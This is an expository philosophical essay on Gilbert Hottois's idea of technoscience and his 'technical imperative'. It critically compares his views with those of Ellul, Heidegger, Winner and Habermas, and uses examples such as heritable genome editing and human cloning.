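# Gilbert Hottois on the autonomy of technique and the technical imperative

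## What Hottois means by technoscience, and why he denies that it is a human tool

Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019) was a Belgian philosopher who taught at the Université libre de Bruxelles. He began as a philosopher of language, publishing his first book, on Wittgenstein, in 1976, then turned to technology and later to bioethics. His main work on technology, *Le signe et la technique* ("Sign and technique"), appeared in 1984. According to his publisher Odile Jacob's notice for *Philosophy of Science, Philosophy of Technology*, he was also a member of a European ethics council and of the Belgian bioethics committee, the kind of bodies he wrote about.

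Hottois rejected the common instrumental view that technology is a set of means for which human beings supply the ends. He thought that this had once been true but no longer was. His subject is *la technique* (here "technique"), which covers all technical means and methods and their development, rather than any single skill or device. He argued that contemporary science and technique had merged into one process, "technoscience", which can remake the people it supposedly serves.

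### From language to technique

He came to this through a puzzle about his own profession. It seemed to him that twentieth-century philosophers had stopped talking about the world and were talking about language instead. In *L'inflation du langage et la dissociation du sens dans la philosophie contemporaine*, Hottois (1986) distinguished two poles of language. One is reference, the connection between words and things outside language. The other, which he called *signifiance*, is the capacity of words to give the world a human colouring and to generate more words through comment, interpretation and reply. He thought philosophers had separated these two poles, which ordinary speech mixes.

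Goffi (1988), in *Gilbert Hottois, penseur de la technique*, gives an example of this from English-speaking philosophy. A physicist says that heat causes a metal bar to expand. The philosopher asks what the physicist means by "cause", and perhaps recommends talking about initial conditions instead, but leaves explaining the expansion to the physicist. Hottois thought French and German philosophers went further, since many of them treated the world itself as a text or a dialogue, which left nothing outside language for words to be about.

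Hottois hypothesized that philosophers retreated into language because science and technique had taken over everything else. Scientists now said what exists, and technicians were beginning to alter the speaking animal that philosophers had always taken as their special subject. This explanation is thin as intellectual history. The retreat into language and the expansion of science and technique overlap in time, but Hottois does not try in the lecture to rule out more ordinary causes, such as the progress of formal logic, which gave philosophers a new kind of work.

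The diagnosis did, however, lead Hottois to a real omission in the philosophy of science, which hardly discussed what researchers physically do to things. Guchet (2011) reports in *Les technosciences* that Hottois found the same assumption in philosophers from the Vienna Circle to Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend, namely that science is basically a matter of theories and representations.

### The word and what it covers

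Hottois meant the word "technoscience" to correct this. In his account, ancient science consisted of looking and saying, in that its practitioners asked what a thing is and answered with a definition. Modern science displaced it through mathematics and experiment, that is, through calculation and technical intervention between the researcher and the world. He calls both "operative", and he put "techno" into the word to show that they are part of research itself and not a later application of it.

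In his encyclopedia entry *Technoscience*, Hottois illustrates the point with the Onco mouse, a line of transgenic mice that researchers use to study how certain cancers begin. The mouse is a living animal, a laboratory model and a patented invention, and the European Union and the United States have quarrelled over whether anyone may own it. It would be hard to say where the science stops and the application starts.

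Hottois regarded the word "technoscience" as his own, and in *Technoscience*, Hottois (2018) refers to the period when he "first thought it up". He is more guarded in the encyclopedia entry, where he dates the coinage to the 1970s and describes his 1978 article "Ethique et techno-science" as the first important occurrence. Guchet calls him the inventor and says he was using the word regularly by the mid-1970s. Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent (2018), in *Is There a French Philosophy of Technology?*, also credit him but date the coinage to the early 1980s, which the title of the 1978 article rules out.

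Other writers have credited Heidegger or Jean-François Lyotard with first using the word, and according to one common account, Gaston Bachelard, the French philosopher of science, used it in 1953. Hottois acknowledged that Bachelard had written of *science technique* as early as 1934. If Bachelard did use the word in 1953, Hottois did not invent it, though he may well have come up with it independently. He has a better claim to the concept, because he wanted to stop giving theory priority at all. Bachelard saw that instruments are part of science, but on Hottois's reading he still treated the instrument as a theory in material form.

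Others then gave the word different meanings. The sociologist Bruno Latour used it in the plural to describe research as a mixture of people, institutions, machines and animals. In France, as Guchet notes, it became largely a term of complaint about science dominated by economic interests. Hottois himself was concerned with what research can do to things, and above all to people.

### Symbols and operations

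Hottois's concept of technoscience rests on a distinction between two ways of relating to anything. A symbolic relation works through language, meaning and values, as when someone interprets a forest without felling it. An operative relation works through calculation and physical manipulation, and it changes the forest regardless of what the forest means to anyone.

Hottois thought the difference is starkest when the thing in question is a human being. His example, from a 1985 lecture published in 1986, is the treatment of mental suffering. A psychoanalyst works only with words, listening to the patient and interpreting what they say. Both assume that the trouble lies in the patient's symbols, in things wrongly said or never said. Chemical, electrical and surgical treatments work without anyone having to understand anything. Current applied to particular zones of the brain can raise or lower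 pain, pleasure, aggression and docility, and the chemistry of the neurotransmitters affects mood, memory and even the intensity of a person's symbolic life. Goffi adds the example of phencyclidine, a veterinary anaesthetic turned street drug, which can bring on a state that clinicians cannot tell from acute schizophrenia. Doctors hoped to learn from it about the role of dopamine in the illness. Goffi remarks that a neurotic has a destiny, whereas the regulation of dopamine is only biochemistry.

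Talk and drugs both change the brain, since any conversation that a patient remembers leaves some trace there. They differ more clearly in how they act. The analyst's words affect the patient by being understood, and the patient can reject them, whereas a drug's effect does not depend on the patient's understanding or agreement. This distinction also has limits, because propaganda works through signs too, and its victims do not seem free to reject it. Hottois did not think that the two relations exist in isolation. In *Le progrès* (1990) he observes that powerful symbols contributed as much as technology to the conquest of the moon, and that people who compare the mind to a computer may be making it easier to treat it as one.

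### Why humanity cannot be the measure

The argument against the instrumental view builds on this power to intervene in people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People judge a tool by the ends they bring to it. To call technique a tool is to make humanity its measure.
2. A measure must not be altered by the thing it measures.
3. Technoscience can alter human beings, including the capacities with which they set ends.
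4. Humanity therefore cannot be the fixed measure of technoscience.

According to Goffi, Hottois's target is the belief that technique as a whole is the means by which humanity will come fully into possession of its own nature, not the ordinary view that a car is a means of transport. (Heidegger had already criticised the instrumental view on other grounds.) The belief Hottois rejects makes sense only if human nature stays the same while technique is applied to it, and Hottois thought that it would not. He listed interventions that ranged from conception to death, and from the individual to the species. In the 1980s some of them, such as in vitro fertilisation and sensory prostheses, were already in use, while others, such as the control of ageing, were speculation.

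The weak point is the premise about measures, which Hottois stated in 1984 in *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien*. It is false as a general rule. A steel ruler lengthens when it gets warm, but engineers still use it because they know by how much and can check it against something else. People can judge changes to themselves in a similar way. A woman deciding whether to start a drug for depression knows that it will change her moods and perhaps her tastes. She can still ask whether it will make her a more patient mother, provided that it does not change her concern for her children. She can change in other ways as long as the values she uses to judge the treatment survive it.

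Hottois replies in the 1990 article that the reach of technoscience extends to the human *logos* itself, the capacity for language and reason from which all values come, and he mentions neuroscience, cognitive science and artificial intelligence. If nothing is out of reach, nobody can count on any part staying intact. But the fact that any part could be altered doesn't mean that every part is altered at once. Actual interventions change some things and leave plenty unchanged by which to judge them.

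A slower version of the argument is harder to dismiss. People with one set of values might approve a change that preserves most of them, the slightly different people who result might approve another, and so on. Each step would pass the test that the woman with the prescription applied. After enough steps, none of the original values need remain, and no one will have approved the overall change. Goffi's example of a treatment that permanently stops ageing shows how much the final values might differ from the original ones. He suggests that people who no longer had to die would find most philosophy from Plato's *Phaedo* to Heidegger as opaque as a layman finds a mineral formation, because they would share none of the experience it deals with.

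Culture also changes people's values without altering their biology. Present-day Europeans, for example, do not share the values of ancient Rome. But cultural change works through symbols and leaves a tradition that later people can read, argue with and draw on to revive abandoned ideas. Hottois has in mind technical operations that could cause biological breaks too deep for such communication to bridge, which would be a new kind of loss. This concern applies to extreme cases and not to interventions such as an artificial hip.

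The argument therefore establishes less than its conclusion suggests. It shows that humanity is not a permanent standard for judging whatever human beings might become, but not that living people cannot judge the changes now available to them. Hottois partly concedes this. In 1990 he writes that no autonomous process treats humanity purely as raw material, even if technoscience tends that way, and that human beings remain its driving force.

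### History and evolution

If humanity cannot be the measure, the usual justification of research, that it brings progress, is also in doubt. This is the subject of the 1990 article. For Hottois, progress is more than change for the better. It presupposes that time is a history structured like a story, with a beginning, a direction and an end that gives the rest its point. He traces this pattern to Augustine, for whom humanity fell, struggles, and will be restored in the City of God. Secular thinkers kept the pattern but made the beginning ignorance or scarcity, and the end freedom, reason or the classless society. In every version, humanity is gradually becoming fully itself. Science and technique help, but the progress that counts is moral and cultural, and in that sense symbolic.

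The sciences have meanwhile placed this story within the much longer time of evolution. Evolution, of matter as well as of life, went on for some fifteen billion years (Hottois's figure) before it produced human beings, and it has causes but no purpose. It also has a future, and Hottois asks, without expecting an answer, what will have become of humanity in one, ten or a hundred million years. His point is that no one can conceive of a tradition lasting a billion years. Nothing in technoscience suggests that evolution should stop at *Homo sapiens*, and human beings have no innate guide to the direction in which they should push it. Once they can intervene in their own biology, they may continue evolution while believing that they are completing history. Research into treating infertility or a genetic disease, for example, relieves suffering and also develops the means of changing the species.

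Hottois suspected that philosophers avoid this thought because they dislike it. Jürgen Habermas had considered self-regulating man-machine systems in which language no longer guides behaviour, and dismissed them as a cybernetic fantasy. It seemed to Hottois that Habermas believed this could not happen because he thought it must not happen. Hottois was gentler with Kant, who had wondered whether some natural revolution might remove humanity to make room for other creatures, but had then quickly returned to the duties of sovereigns.

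This argument is effective against the idea that progress is destined, but it has little force against the idea that things can improve. Fewer children can die this decade than last without history having a goal, and Hottois readily grants that humanity has benefited immensely from technoscience. People can also have purposes even if the evolution they are part of has none. Hottois accepts that individuals and groups act for ends, and doubts only that one end can span all the generations. He keeps a notion of progress close to Kant's, in which the fulfilment of humanity is an idea and a moral duty but is not guaranteed.

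### If science also explains

Goffi, on the whole an admirer of Hottois, thought one part of his argument was unsound. Someone might object to the word "technoscience" that pure research is still theory, whatever engineers do with it later. Hottois replied that the purity of pure research is mathematical, and that mathematics is itself operative because it manipulates signs that one need not understand to use. On this account, no part of science is purely theoretical.

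Goffi replies that this is simply instrumentalism, a well-known and contested position in the philosophy of science. Instrumentalists hold that a physical theory is a device for predicting results, and that it neither describes nor explains anything. (This is a thesis about theories, unrelated to the instrumental view of technique.) Goffi objects that explanation and prediction do not always go together, and cites Darwin's theory of evolution as the standard case. He adds that if theories were bare formalism, nobody could write popular science, yet people do. If theory is distinct from manipulation, even if only in principle, then strictly speaking there is no such thing as technoscience.

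The objection seems right, and Hottois has a special reason to accept it. His case against progress depends on the theories of evolution and cosmology being true. If they are only devices for generating predictions, they give no grounds for believing that humanity is a late and unplanned product of a process without a goal.

The word still applies in a looser sense. Researchers get much of their knowledge by making and altering things, whether or not that knowledge explains anything, and the Onco mouse is still awkward to classify. The contrast between science and technoscience may also be more useful as a pair of poles than as a way to sort disciplines. *Primer Science Technoscience*, a paper from a Franco-German research project, presents it as a field of tensions in which to place an object of research. Science as defined there also often uses technology to produce and represent phenomena,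 so using instruments is not enough to make research technoscientific.

The argument about the human measure depends only on research giving people power over bodies and brains, so it doesn't require the strict sense. A science that explains gives people more of that power. Someone who knows why a neurotransmitter affects mood is better placed to change moods than someone who has only noticed that it does.

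## Autonomous growth and the maxim that whatever can be done will be done

In *Le signe et la technique*, Hottois denied that anybody controls how far the power to alter people goes, which makes that power more worrying. He held that technique grows without a goal and has no internal limit, and that people who believe they are directing it are often justifying after the fact what has happened anyway.

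### Growth without a goal

In the reissued *Le signe et la technique* (Hottois, 2018), the section on this subject is titled "Une croissance autonome aveugle" (a blind autonomous growth). It belongs to a part called "Le règne technique", and *règne* can mean a biological kingdom, like the animal kingdom. *L'accompagnamento filosofico alle tecnoscienze* (Vacca, 2008), a master's thesis that follows the book closely, explains that Hottois thought of technique as a new kingdom that needs human beings to survive and grow but is not governed by them. Animals similarly depend on plants without being governed by them.

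According to Vacca, Hottois blamed two mistakes for the belief that human creativity directs technical growth. One is the instrumental view. The other is picturing the whole process as the work of a single inventor or artist who has something in mind and then makes it. An individual inventor has an aim, but Hottois thought that all inventions taken together serve no common aim. They form what he called a "combinatorial proliferation" in every direction at once.

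Goffi explains the comparison with biology. Mutations occur when they can, and nothing screens them beforehand or directs them towards a goal. On Hottois's account, technique develops in the same way, so every possibility tends towards existence and will one day be realised.

Part of this is a causal claim, which is plausible without any appeal to biology. Existing techniques supply the parts for new ones, many people try out combinations, and none of them is aiming at the overall result. Nothing in the techniques themselves gives anyone a reason to stop. The rest is analogy, and Vacca presents "techno-evolution" as one. Hottois used it to point out formal resemblances between the history of technique and the history of life, and to allow for the possibility that technical change might amount to a mutation of the human species rather than just another episode in its history.

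The analogy with biological evolution fails in two ways. Mutations happen without anyone intending them, whereas people build pumps deliberately, so although technical growth may be blind as a whole, its individual steps are not. Biology also does not support the idea that every possibility will be realised. Natural selection eliminates many mutations, and most of the organisms that could exist have never evolved.

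Technique could not exhaust its possibilities either. A hundred components allow more than 10^30 combinations, far too many for anyone to try. Some possibilities also disappear before anyone acts on them. Many languages, for example, died out unrecorded even though portable sound recorders existed while their last speakers were alive. The maxim that whatever can be done will be done is therefore false if taken literally. Hottois needs a narrower claim about possibilities that somebody notices and has some reason to pursue, which brings human motives back into the account.

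Hottois is more careful in the 1990 article, where he writes that research and development *tend* to follow what is technically possible much more than any social, political or ethical norm. He credits this point largely to the French social theorist Jacques Ellul. He adds that people tend to shape the process at least as much as they are subject to it.

### The wording of the maxim

The same article contains the maxim that Hottois calls the technical imperative: "Il faut faire tout ce qui est possible, effectuer toutes les expériences" (everything possible must be done, and every experiment carried out). Some pages later he repeats it in slightly different words and calls it *anéthique*, meaning that it lies outside ethics altogether.

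He introduces it while disagreeing with Jürgen Habermas about power. The French word *puissance* means both power and potential, and Hottois thought that political philosophers attended only to the first. Power as domination is a relation between people in which one commands and another obeys, so they cannot talk as equals. A better political order might correct that. Power as open possibility is the capacity to change things, with no limit fixed in advance, and it would exist even if nobody dominated anybody.

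Suppose a thoroughly democratic country let all parents choose their children's genes. Even without a tyrant, the descendants of different families might be unable to understand one another after enough generations. Hottois calls this a technical splitting of the species, as opposed to the political splitting that domination causes. The two are harder to separate than he allows, since parents who choose a child's genes exercise power over someone who cannot object, and money strongly influences which possibilities people explore. But the case shows why he thought abolishing domination would not be enough.

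The maxim itself is ambiguous. French speakers use *il faut* for duties, as in "one must keep one's promises", and also for plain necessities, as in "one must die some day". At least four claims are in play:

- **Everything is possible.** Nothing in matter, life or human nature sets a limit in advance to what technique can make of it.
- **Everything is permitted.** No moral rule excludes any of it.
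- **Everything ought to be done.** To leave a possibility untried is a failing.
- **Everything will be done.** Sooner or later someone will carry out each possibility.

Commentators and Hottois move between these readings. Goffi takes the slogan "Tout est possible" in both a theoretical and an ethical sense, so that it covers both possibility and permission. He contrasts it with older principles, from Plato to Popper, which always ruled something out, and notes that Hannah Arendt described "everything is possible" as the basic belief of totalitarianism. Vacca distinguishes the slogan from the command to do whatever is possible. In *La technoscience*, a lecture on hostile and friendly attitudes to technology, Hottois joins the command to the forecast when he explains Ellul's view that what is technically possible will be realised and that human beings merely apply the imperative.

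None of these claims entails the next. People can poison a reservoir but aren't permitted to. They are permitted to count the bricks in a wall but have no duty to. They have a duty to keep their promises but often break them. The forecast doesn't depend on the claims about permission and duty, because one person could still do what everyone else agreed was wrong.

### What the forecast needs

A forecast of this kind depends on numbers. The following illustration is not Hottois's. Suppose that some act is technically feasible, that *n* laboratories are able to perform it, and that each has the same small chance *p* of doing so in any one year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them acts within *t* years is

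1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

Let *p* be 0.1%, so that any given laboratory is almost certain to refrain this year. With 50 laboratories and 50 years, the chance that someone acts is 1 − 0.999^2500, or about 92%. With 5 laboratories, it is 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22%. So a result can be very likely even though nearly everyone refuses nearly all the time, and the separate decisions of the people involved are enough to produce it.

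The 92% figure depends on many actors deciding independently, but real laboratories share funders, laws and fears. If there is an even chance that some common obstacle stops all 50, the figure drops to 46%. The forecast also depends on a long period in which the yearly chance doesn't fall too fast. Suppose each laboratory's 0.1% halved every year because the stigma grew or researchers lost interest. Then the chance that at least one of the 50 had acted would level off at just under 10%.

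Hottois thought in millions of years, and over that time anything with a steady chance of happening, however small, becomes almost certain to happen. A government can infer very little from this about the next fifty years.

### Edited embryos and cloned babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that later generations can inherit the change. It is a very good example for Hottois, because one researcher went ahead with it despite general disapproval. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to proceed before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese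 court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

Human reproductive cloning has so far not followed the maxim. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, proved that an adult mammal could be cloned, and researchers in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method in 2018. A company linked to a religious sect claimed a cloned baby in 2002, but neither it nor anyone else had produced evidence of one by the mid-2020s. Cloning is a fair test because Goffi listed it in 1988 among the still unrealized interventions that Hottois's argument covered.

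Many countries forbid both cloning and editing, so law alone can't explain the difference. Cloning often fails and tends to produce sick animals, so attempting it in humans would be dangerous. Demand is also weak, since most people who want a child can have one in other ways. Editing was meant to have a medical benefit, though He's critics thought this didn't justify the risk.

A defender of the forecast can reply that cloning hasn't happened yet. No amount of waiting could refute "sooner or later", although a single birth would confirm it. Goffi's version of the argument adds that if a feared intervention turns out to be impossible, even more radical ones will be possible, and people will carry those out. It is hard to see what could count against a prediction in this form.

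The maxim becomes testable once someone attaches probabilities to it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 50 laboratories have been able to clone a human being for the past 30 years. If each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year, the chance of no clone by now would be 22%, so the lack of one would prove little. If each had a 1% chance, the probability of no clone would be about one in 3.5 million, and we could reasonably conclude that the estimate was wrong. Hottois offers no such figures in the 1990 article. His maxim works better as a warning against relying on everyone's restraint than as a prediction about any particular experiment.

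Doing something once is also far from making it a practice. Hottois was worried about changes to the human species, and a few edited children do not change the species. He Jiankui's experiment made repetition harder in one respect, because China later made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

### Winner's different imperative

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) defines technologies as structures that can work only if people rearrange the surroundings to suit them. He calls this requirement the "technological imperative", and it helps to explain how a practice takes hold. Cars need factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. Heart transplants need donor hearts, so they turned the human heart into a scarce resource.

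This imperative is conditional. If people have chosen a means to a result they want, they must also provide whatever the means requires. It applies after a choice, whereas Hottois's maxim concerns what people will try in the first place. A society can accept Winner's point and still decide not to build a particular technology. But once it has built its daily life around electricity, it will feel bound to supply the power stations, and anyone who objects will seem foolish or malicious. No health service or industry depends on heritable editing in this way.

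Winner also gives a less metaphysical account of undirected growth than Hottois does. He observes that modern societies expect new technology to do more than anyone planned, and rely on it to do so. They call the accumulated surprises progress and treat any demand to know the results in advance as an attack on it. Some of the bad results were not hard to foresee. Cities, for example, could have predicted rising noise and limited it before it damaged people's health. Winner calls this pattern "voluntary determinism", because societies drift only as long as they choose not to look ahead. On this view, the blindness Hottois attributes to technique is at least partly a habit of the people who use it.

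### Who decides?

Critics of autonomy go further and deny that there is any drift to explain. In his lecture, Hottois groups the Frankfurt School, to which Habermas belongs, with the social constructivists, who study how social groups shape science and technology. Both, in his summary, hold that people always want and plan technical development, through politics, business and law. On this view, talk of an autonomous process is a mystification that serves a minority, sometimes described as "techno-capitalist", by clearing it of blame for the damage. Hottois associates Habermas with the remedy of having everyone affected take part in the decisions, equally informed and free to argue. Other critics accept that communities decide but doubt that they could all agree, and think they might reasonably develop different technologies.

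The objection is right about responsibility. Each probability in the laboratory example stands for a decision that someone makes. The number of laboratories and their willingness to act depend on laws, budgets and reputations, and cutting 50 laboratories to 5 lowers the chance that at least one acts from 92% to 22%. A researcher who says that someone else would have done it anyway may be correct, because removing one laboratory out of 50 lowers that chance by less than half a percentage point, but the researcher still chose to act.

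The same example also shows where the objection falls short. If 50 groups each decide for themselves, interested people make every decision, but none of them controls whether the thing happens. Hottois's account would be weaker if he denied that people make these decisions, and at times he comes close to doing so. In a passage from the 1984 book, quoted by Vacca, he writes that people obey technique first and then find ideological reasons that give them an illusion of freedom. If every reason people give counts as a rationalisation, no evidence of human choice could count against the autonomy of technique.

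Michel Henry, a French phenomenologist, objected on different grounds. Phenomenology starts from lived experience, and Hottois reports in the lecture that Henry traced every relation to the world back to it, including the detached relation cultivated by science. Henry concluded that a technique independent of living subjects is an illusion. He argued that the illusion arises when life tries to escape its own suffering by treating itself as an object, and he called the resulting civilisation a barbarism.

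Henry's argument counts against any suggestion that technique could have begun without people. It has less force against Hottois, who already accepted that technique needs people, because something that originates in human experience can still escape human control. The two are also closer than the dispute suggests, since Hottois writes in the 1990 article that the technical imperative exists only because something in human beings responds to it, namely a desire to use the freedom of research without regard for any value. He leaves open what in people pushes them out of humanity and what pushes them to fulfil their humanity.

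Habermas had called the thesis of autonomous technical progress quite evidently false. Hottois answered with his complaint about the slide from "this must not happen" to "this cannot happen". He found it odd that philosophers of Habermas's kind seemed sure that self-regulating man-machine systems could never exist, yet did not conclude that the idea was harmless. He admitted that they could reply that a fantasy can do harm by changing how people think of themselves, even if nobody can build what it describes, so he had only an impression that their view was wishful thinking.

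Even if the impression is correct, the reply concerns only what is possible. Habermas could have granted that people may one day be able to regulate one another like machines, and still have denied that technique is autonomous, on the grounds that this would happen only if some of them chose it. Hottois gives good reasons not to feel safe merely because an outcome would be dreadful, and the edited twins support his point, but these reasons don't show that technique is autonomous.

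By the end of the 1990 article, Hottois has moved some way towards his critics. He still sees a tendency for politicians of the left and the right to go along with whatever technoscience makes possible, but he attributes it to a belief that technoscientific development is the key to all progress and the only form the future can take. That belief is open to argument, and people who gave it up would have less reason to feel obliged to pursue each new possibility.

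## How Hottois differs from Ellul and Heidegger

Two older thinkers had already denied that technique is a tool in human hands. Hottois took much of his thesis that technique develops on its own from Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and Protestant lay theologian. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) had attacked this instrumental view in the 1950s. Hottois accepted much of what both said about the modern world, but he thought they were mistaken about where to look for a way out.

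### Ellul's chain of necessities

Ellul wrote his first book on technique in 1950 and published it in 1954. In the foreword to his later book *The Technological Bluff*, he recalls that he wanted to call the first book "The Technical Society", but his publisher was planning a book of his own with that title. The title would have suited Ellul's book, since he counts as technique any rational method for getting results efficiently, including those used in policing and propaganda.

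In *The Technological Society*, Ellul describes how one technique makes another necessary. Machines produced more goods than the market could absorb, so people had to organise distribution and consumption. That required disciplined labour, and tired workers in big cities needed mass amusements. Someone had to coordinate all this and overrule those who objected, so the state developed new techniques of administration. Since people work badly under compulsion alone, propaganda and psychological management followed. Nobody planned the result, and Ellul thinks nobody can change one part of it without changing the whole.

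Ellul calls technique autonomous. In a passage that Hottois quotes in his lecture *La technoscience*, Ellul says that technique drives political and economic change, whatever politicians believe. He also considers it independent of morality, which may judge moral problems but has no say in technical ones.

Ellul argues that technique also overrides cultures, spreading mainly through war and commerce. Conquered peoples adopted the machines that had defeated them, partly to free themselves, and their older ways of life collapsed. He thought all countries were following the same path, with France thirty years behind the United States and China perhaps eighty. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) adds that technique has become the environment people live in, as nature once was. It breaks up what it finds, whether a landscape or a craftsman's work, into units it can recombine.

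In one of Ellul's examples, "necessity" means only that the alternative was more expensive. The French built an oil port at Lavera, on the Mediterranean, to international specifications, because tankers of more than 30,000 tons needed a deeper channel, special docks and relay reservoirs. Ellul says that it was clearly impossible to go on without these. But he also says that unloading the big tankers into small boats added about three dollars to the cost of each ton of crude oil, so France could have carried on as before by paying that much more.

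Ellul could reply that a country which pays such a premium on everything will end up poorer and weaker than its rivals. This is a good reply, but it attributes much of the pressure to rivalry between states and between firms, the political and economic forces that technique is supposed to govern.

Hottois's summary in the lecture follows Ellul closely on all this, including the claim that it is a myth that technique serves human beings. The "technical imperative" also appears there, but as part of an account of Ellul, so the lecture is poor evidence of Hottois's own views. The 1984 book, where Hottois gave the imperative its own section, and the 1990 article on progress are better evidence.

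The lecture also reports Ellul's claim that a technical culture is "essentially impossible". On this view, a real culture is symbolic, belongs to a particular place and history, and leaves people free to choose among possibilities. Technique offers the most efficient solution, which is the same everywhere, and so leaves nothing to choose. According to Vacca, Ellul also thought that a technical culture could not help people deal with death, the meaning of life, or good and evil.

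The argument from efficiency is weak, because engineers can't say whether trams or buses are more efficient for a city until someone has decided how much quiet streets are worth. The point about death is stronger, since a family can't learn how to mourn from a technical procedure. But it shows only that technique is not a whole culture, and a culture could include both technique and mourning rites.

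### Heidegger and the history of Being

Ellul asks how technique grows, whereas Heidegger asks what it is. His essay "The Question Concerning Technology" appeared in 1954, the same year as Ellul's book. As Hottois presents it, the account has four steps:

1. For the early Greeks, whatever exists is *physis*, or nature, which grows and shows itself of its own accord. Some of it needs help, and *technē* is the human skill that gives this help. A farmer who sows a field and tends it is helping the seed to become what it already tends to be.
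2. Western thinkers gradually lost this sense of helping. Plato separated theory from making. Descartes wanted human beings to master nature, and preferred calculation to language. With Nietzsche, all values came to depend on free decisions that could no longer aim at anything except more power.
3. Nature is now a stock of energy and materials for unlimited use. Heidegger's own example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, which turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. People become stock as well, as in the phrase "human resources".
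4. Heidegger calls this ordering *Gestell*, which translators usually render as "enframing". It takes in everything, including the people who believe that they are in charge of it.

Hottois finds in Heidegger's account both an autonomy of technique and a denial of it. Technique is autonomous in that it only seems to serve human beings, and in fact draws them into exploiting nature and themselves. But it also depends on "Being", Heidegger's word for what it means for anything to exist at all. Technique is the modern way of understanding Being, or rather of forgetting it, in which things appear only as material to manipulate. The two claims are compatible because technique can be independent of human decisions and still depend on Being.

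So neither regulation nor better machines can cure the trouble, and people can't just decide to see things differently. They can at most prepare for a new way of thinking and speaking that respects inherited language and listens to it. Hottois reports that for Heidegger the greatest danger is the technical capture of language through the artificial languages of computing.

Historians can check Ellul's chain against the records of ports and factories, but nobody can check Heidegger's claim that Being has withdrawn. Heidegger would answer that he was not offering a causal explanation, but then his account doesn't explain why technique grows. It supports the autonomy of technique only in the sense that people did not choose the outlook within which they make their choices.

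Hottois's summary of Heidegger is recognisable, but it makes him more hostile to technique than he was. In the lecture, Hottois classes him under technophobia and says that the solution is obviously not to be found in technique. Heidegger, in his essay, quotes Hölderlin's line that where the danger is, the saving power also grows, and applies it to the essence of technique. He hoped that thinking about enframing might loosen its hold, and he looked to art, which the Greeks had also called *technē*. In a 1955 speech he recommended using technical devices while remaining able to let go of them. None of this gives engineers a part in the rescue, so Hottois reads him correctly on that point.

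### Whether language can have the last word

The three positions compare as follows. The Heidegger column gives Hottois's reading of him.

| | Ellul | Heidegger | Hottois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is technique a tool? | No, it is a system and an environment | No, it is a way in which things show themselves | No longer, because it can remake its users |
| What drives it? | Each technique makes others necessary | The history of Being | Blind combination, and a human desire to try what is possible |
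| Can people redirect it? | Not through politics | Not by their own will, though they can prepare for a change | In part, but not towards one final goal |
| Where does rescue lie? | In Christian tradition | In a new way of thinking and speaking | Not in language alone |

Ellul and Heidegger differ less about rescue than the table suggests. In the lecture, Hottois says that both see the human being as the symbolic animal, who can be saved only by coming to terms with the human condition in words and symbols, not by endlessly rebuilding it through technical means. Ellul names the tradition people should return to, while Heidegger leaves it open.

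One of Hottois's two reasons for disagreeing comes from his diagnosis of philosophy as a retreat into language. In his 1985 lecture on the inflation of language, he traced a path from Heidegger to his pupil Hans-Georg Gadamer that ended with philosophers finding nothing but language wherever they looked. If that retreat was a reaction to technique, more attention to language is unlikely to cure it. Ellul had supplied part of this diagnosis. Hottois opened the lecture with Ellul's remark that the contemporary inflation of language is a mechanical, compensating reaction of the technical system.

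Ellul had an answer that was not open to Heidegger. As a Protestant, he believed that the saving word comes from God and so isn't part of the human language that technique has destabilized. This answer depends on whether such a word exists, which Hottois's account of technique does not settle.

The other reason is survival. Near the end of *La technoscience*, Hottois writes that traditional religion and metaphysics let humanity go beyond itself only in symbols, and that a species that accepts this limit can expect only physical annihilation in the medium or long term. For example, the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, regardless of the meaning people give to this.

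Hottois has shown that words are not enough to save humanity physically, but people would still need them to decide what was worth saving. Ellul and Heidegger wanted people to be able to live a meaningful life, and a species could survive for a billion years without one. It is also not obvious that escaping a dying planet would require altering human nature rather than building ships.

### Ellul's preface and the charge of technophobia

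Ellul wrote the preface to Hottois's *Le signe et la technique* in 1984, and the two men agreed on a great deal. Goffi points out that Ellul had already described technical development as having no goal. Both held that technique had become an environment that encloses nature. In the 1985 lecture, Hottois quoted with approval Ellul's warning that once technique enslaves speech, it enslaves everything.

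They already differed about what to do. The reissued book's contents list, which does not include Ellul's preface, shows that Hottois gave one section to "philosophical technophobia" and another to "the anti-technicist reaction". At the end of the 1985 lecture, he asked his listeners not to mistake his analysis for an attack on technique. He wanted philosophers to take an interest in the environment in which they live, think and die. Goffi accordingly described his attitude as resistance, but not technophobia.

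In the later lecture, which dates from 1999 at the earliest, Hottois calls Ellul "a sort of archetype" of the technophobe. He says Ellul stressed one aspect of technique, the "alleged" autonomy of its development, to the point of caricature. The word "alleged" is surprising because Hottois had himself written about "a blind autonomous growth".

This is partly because Hottois was using "technophobia" in a new sense. In 1985 he had meant philosophers' refusal to look at technique, which they hid from themselves by treating science as a kind of discourse. Ellul had been studying technique for more than thirty years, so the charge did not apply to him, and Hottois cited him as an ally. In the later lecture the word means hostility. Hottois begins that lecture with three inadequate attitudes to technique that Pierre Ducassé, a historian of technique, had distinguished in the 1950s: hostility,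 enthusiasm and indifference. Ellul is a much better example of hostility than of indifference.

Hottois also changed his mind about Ellul, whom he went on thinking about for years. A library catalogue indexes his article *Symbolisation et technoscience* (Hottois, 1994) under Ellul's name. Vacca reports that in a 1996 book Hottois still admired Ellul and agreed with him that technoscience has no conception of what a human being is. But he now complained that Ellul saw only control and domination in technique, treated inventions as the output of a blind process of combination, and missed the creativity of research.

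That complaint also applies to Hottois's own earlier work, since in 1984 he described technical growth as a "combinatorial proliferation". Both writers describe nearly the same mechanism. Ellul thought it would leave people no freedom, whereas the later Hottois thought that a process nobody can foresee may also create possibilities worth having. It could do both, and we cannot tell from the mechanism alone which will predominate.

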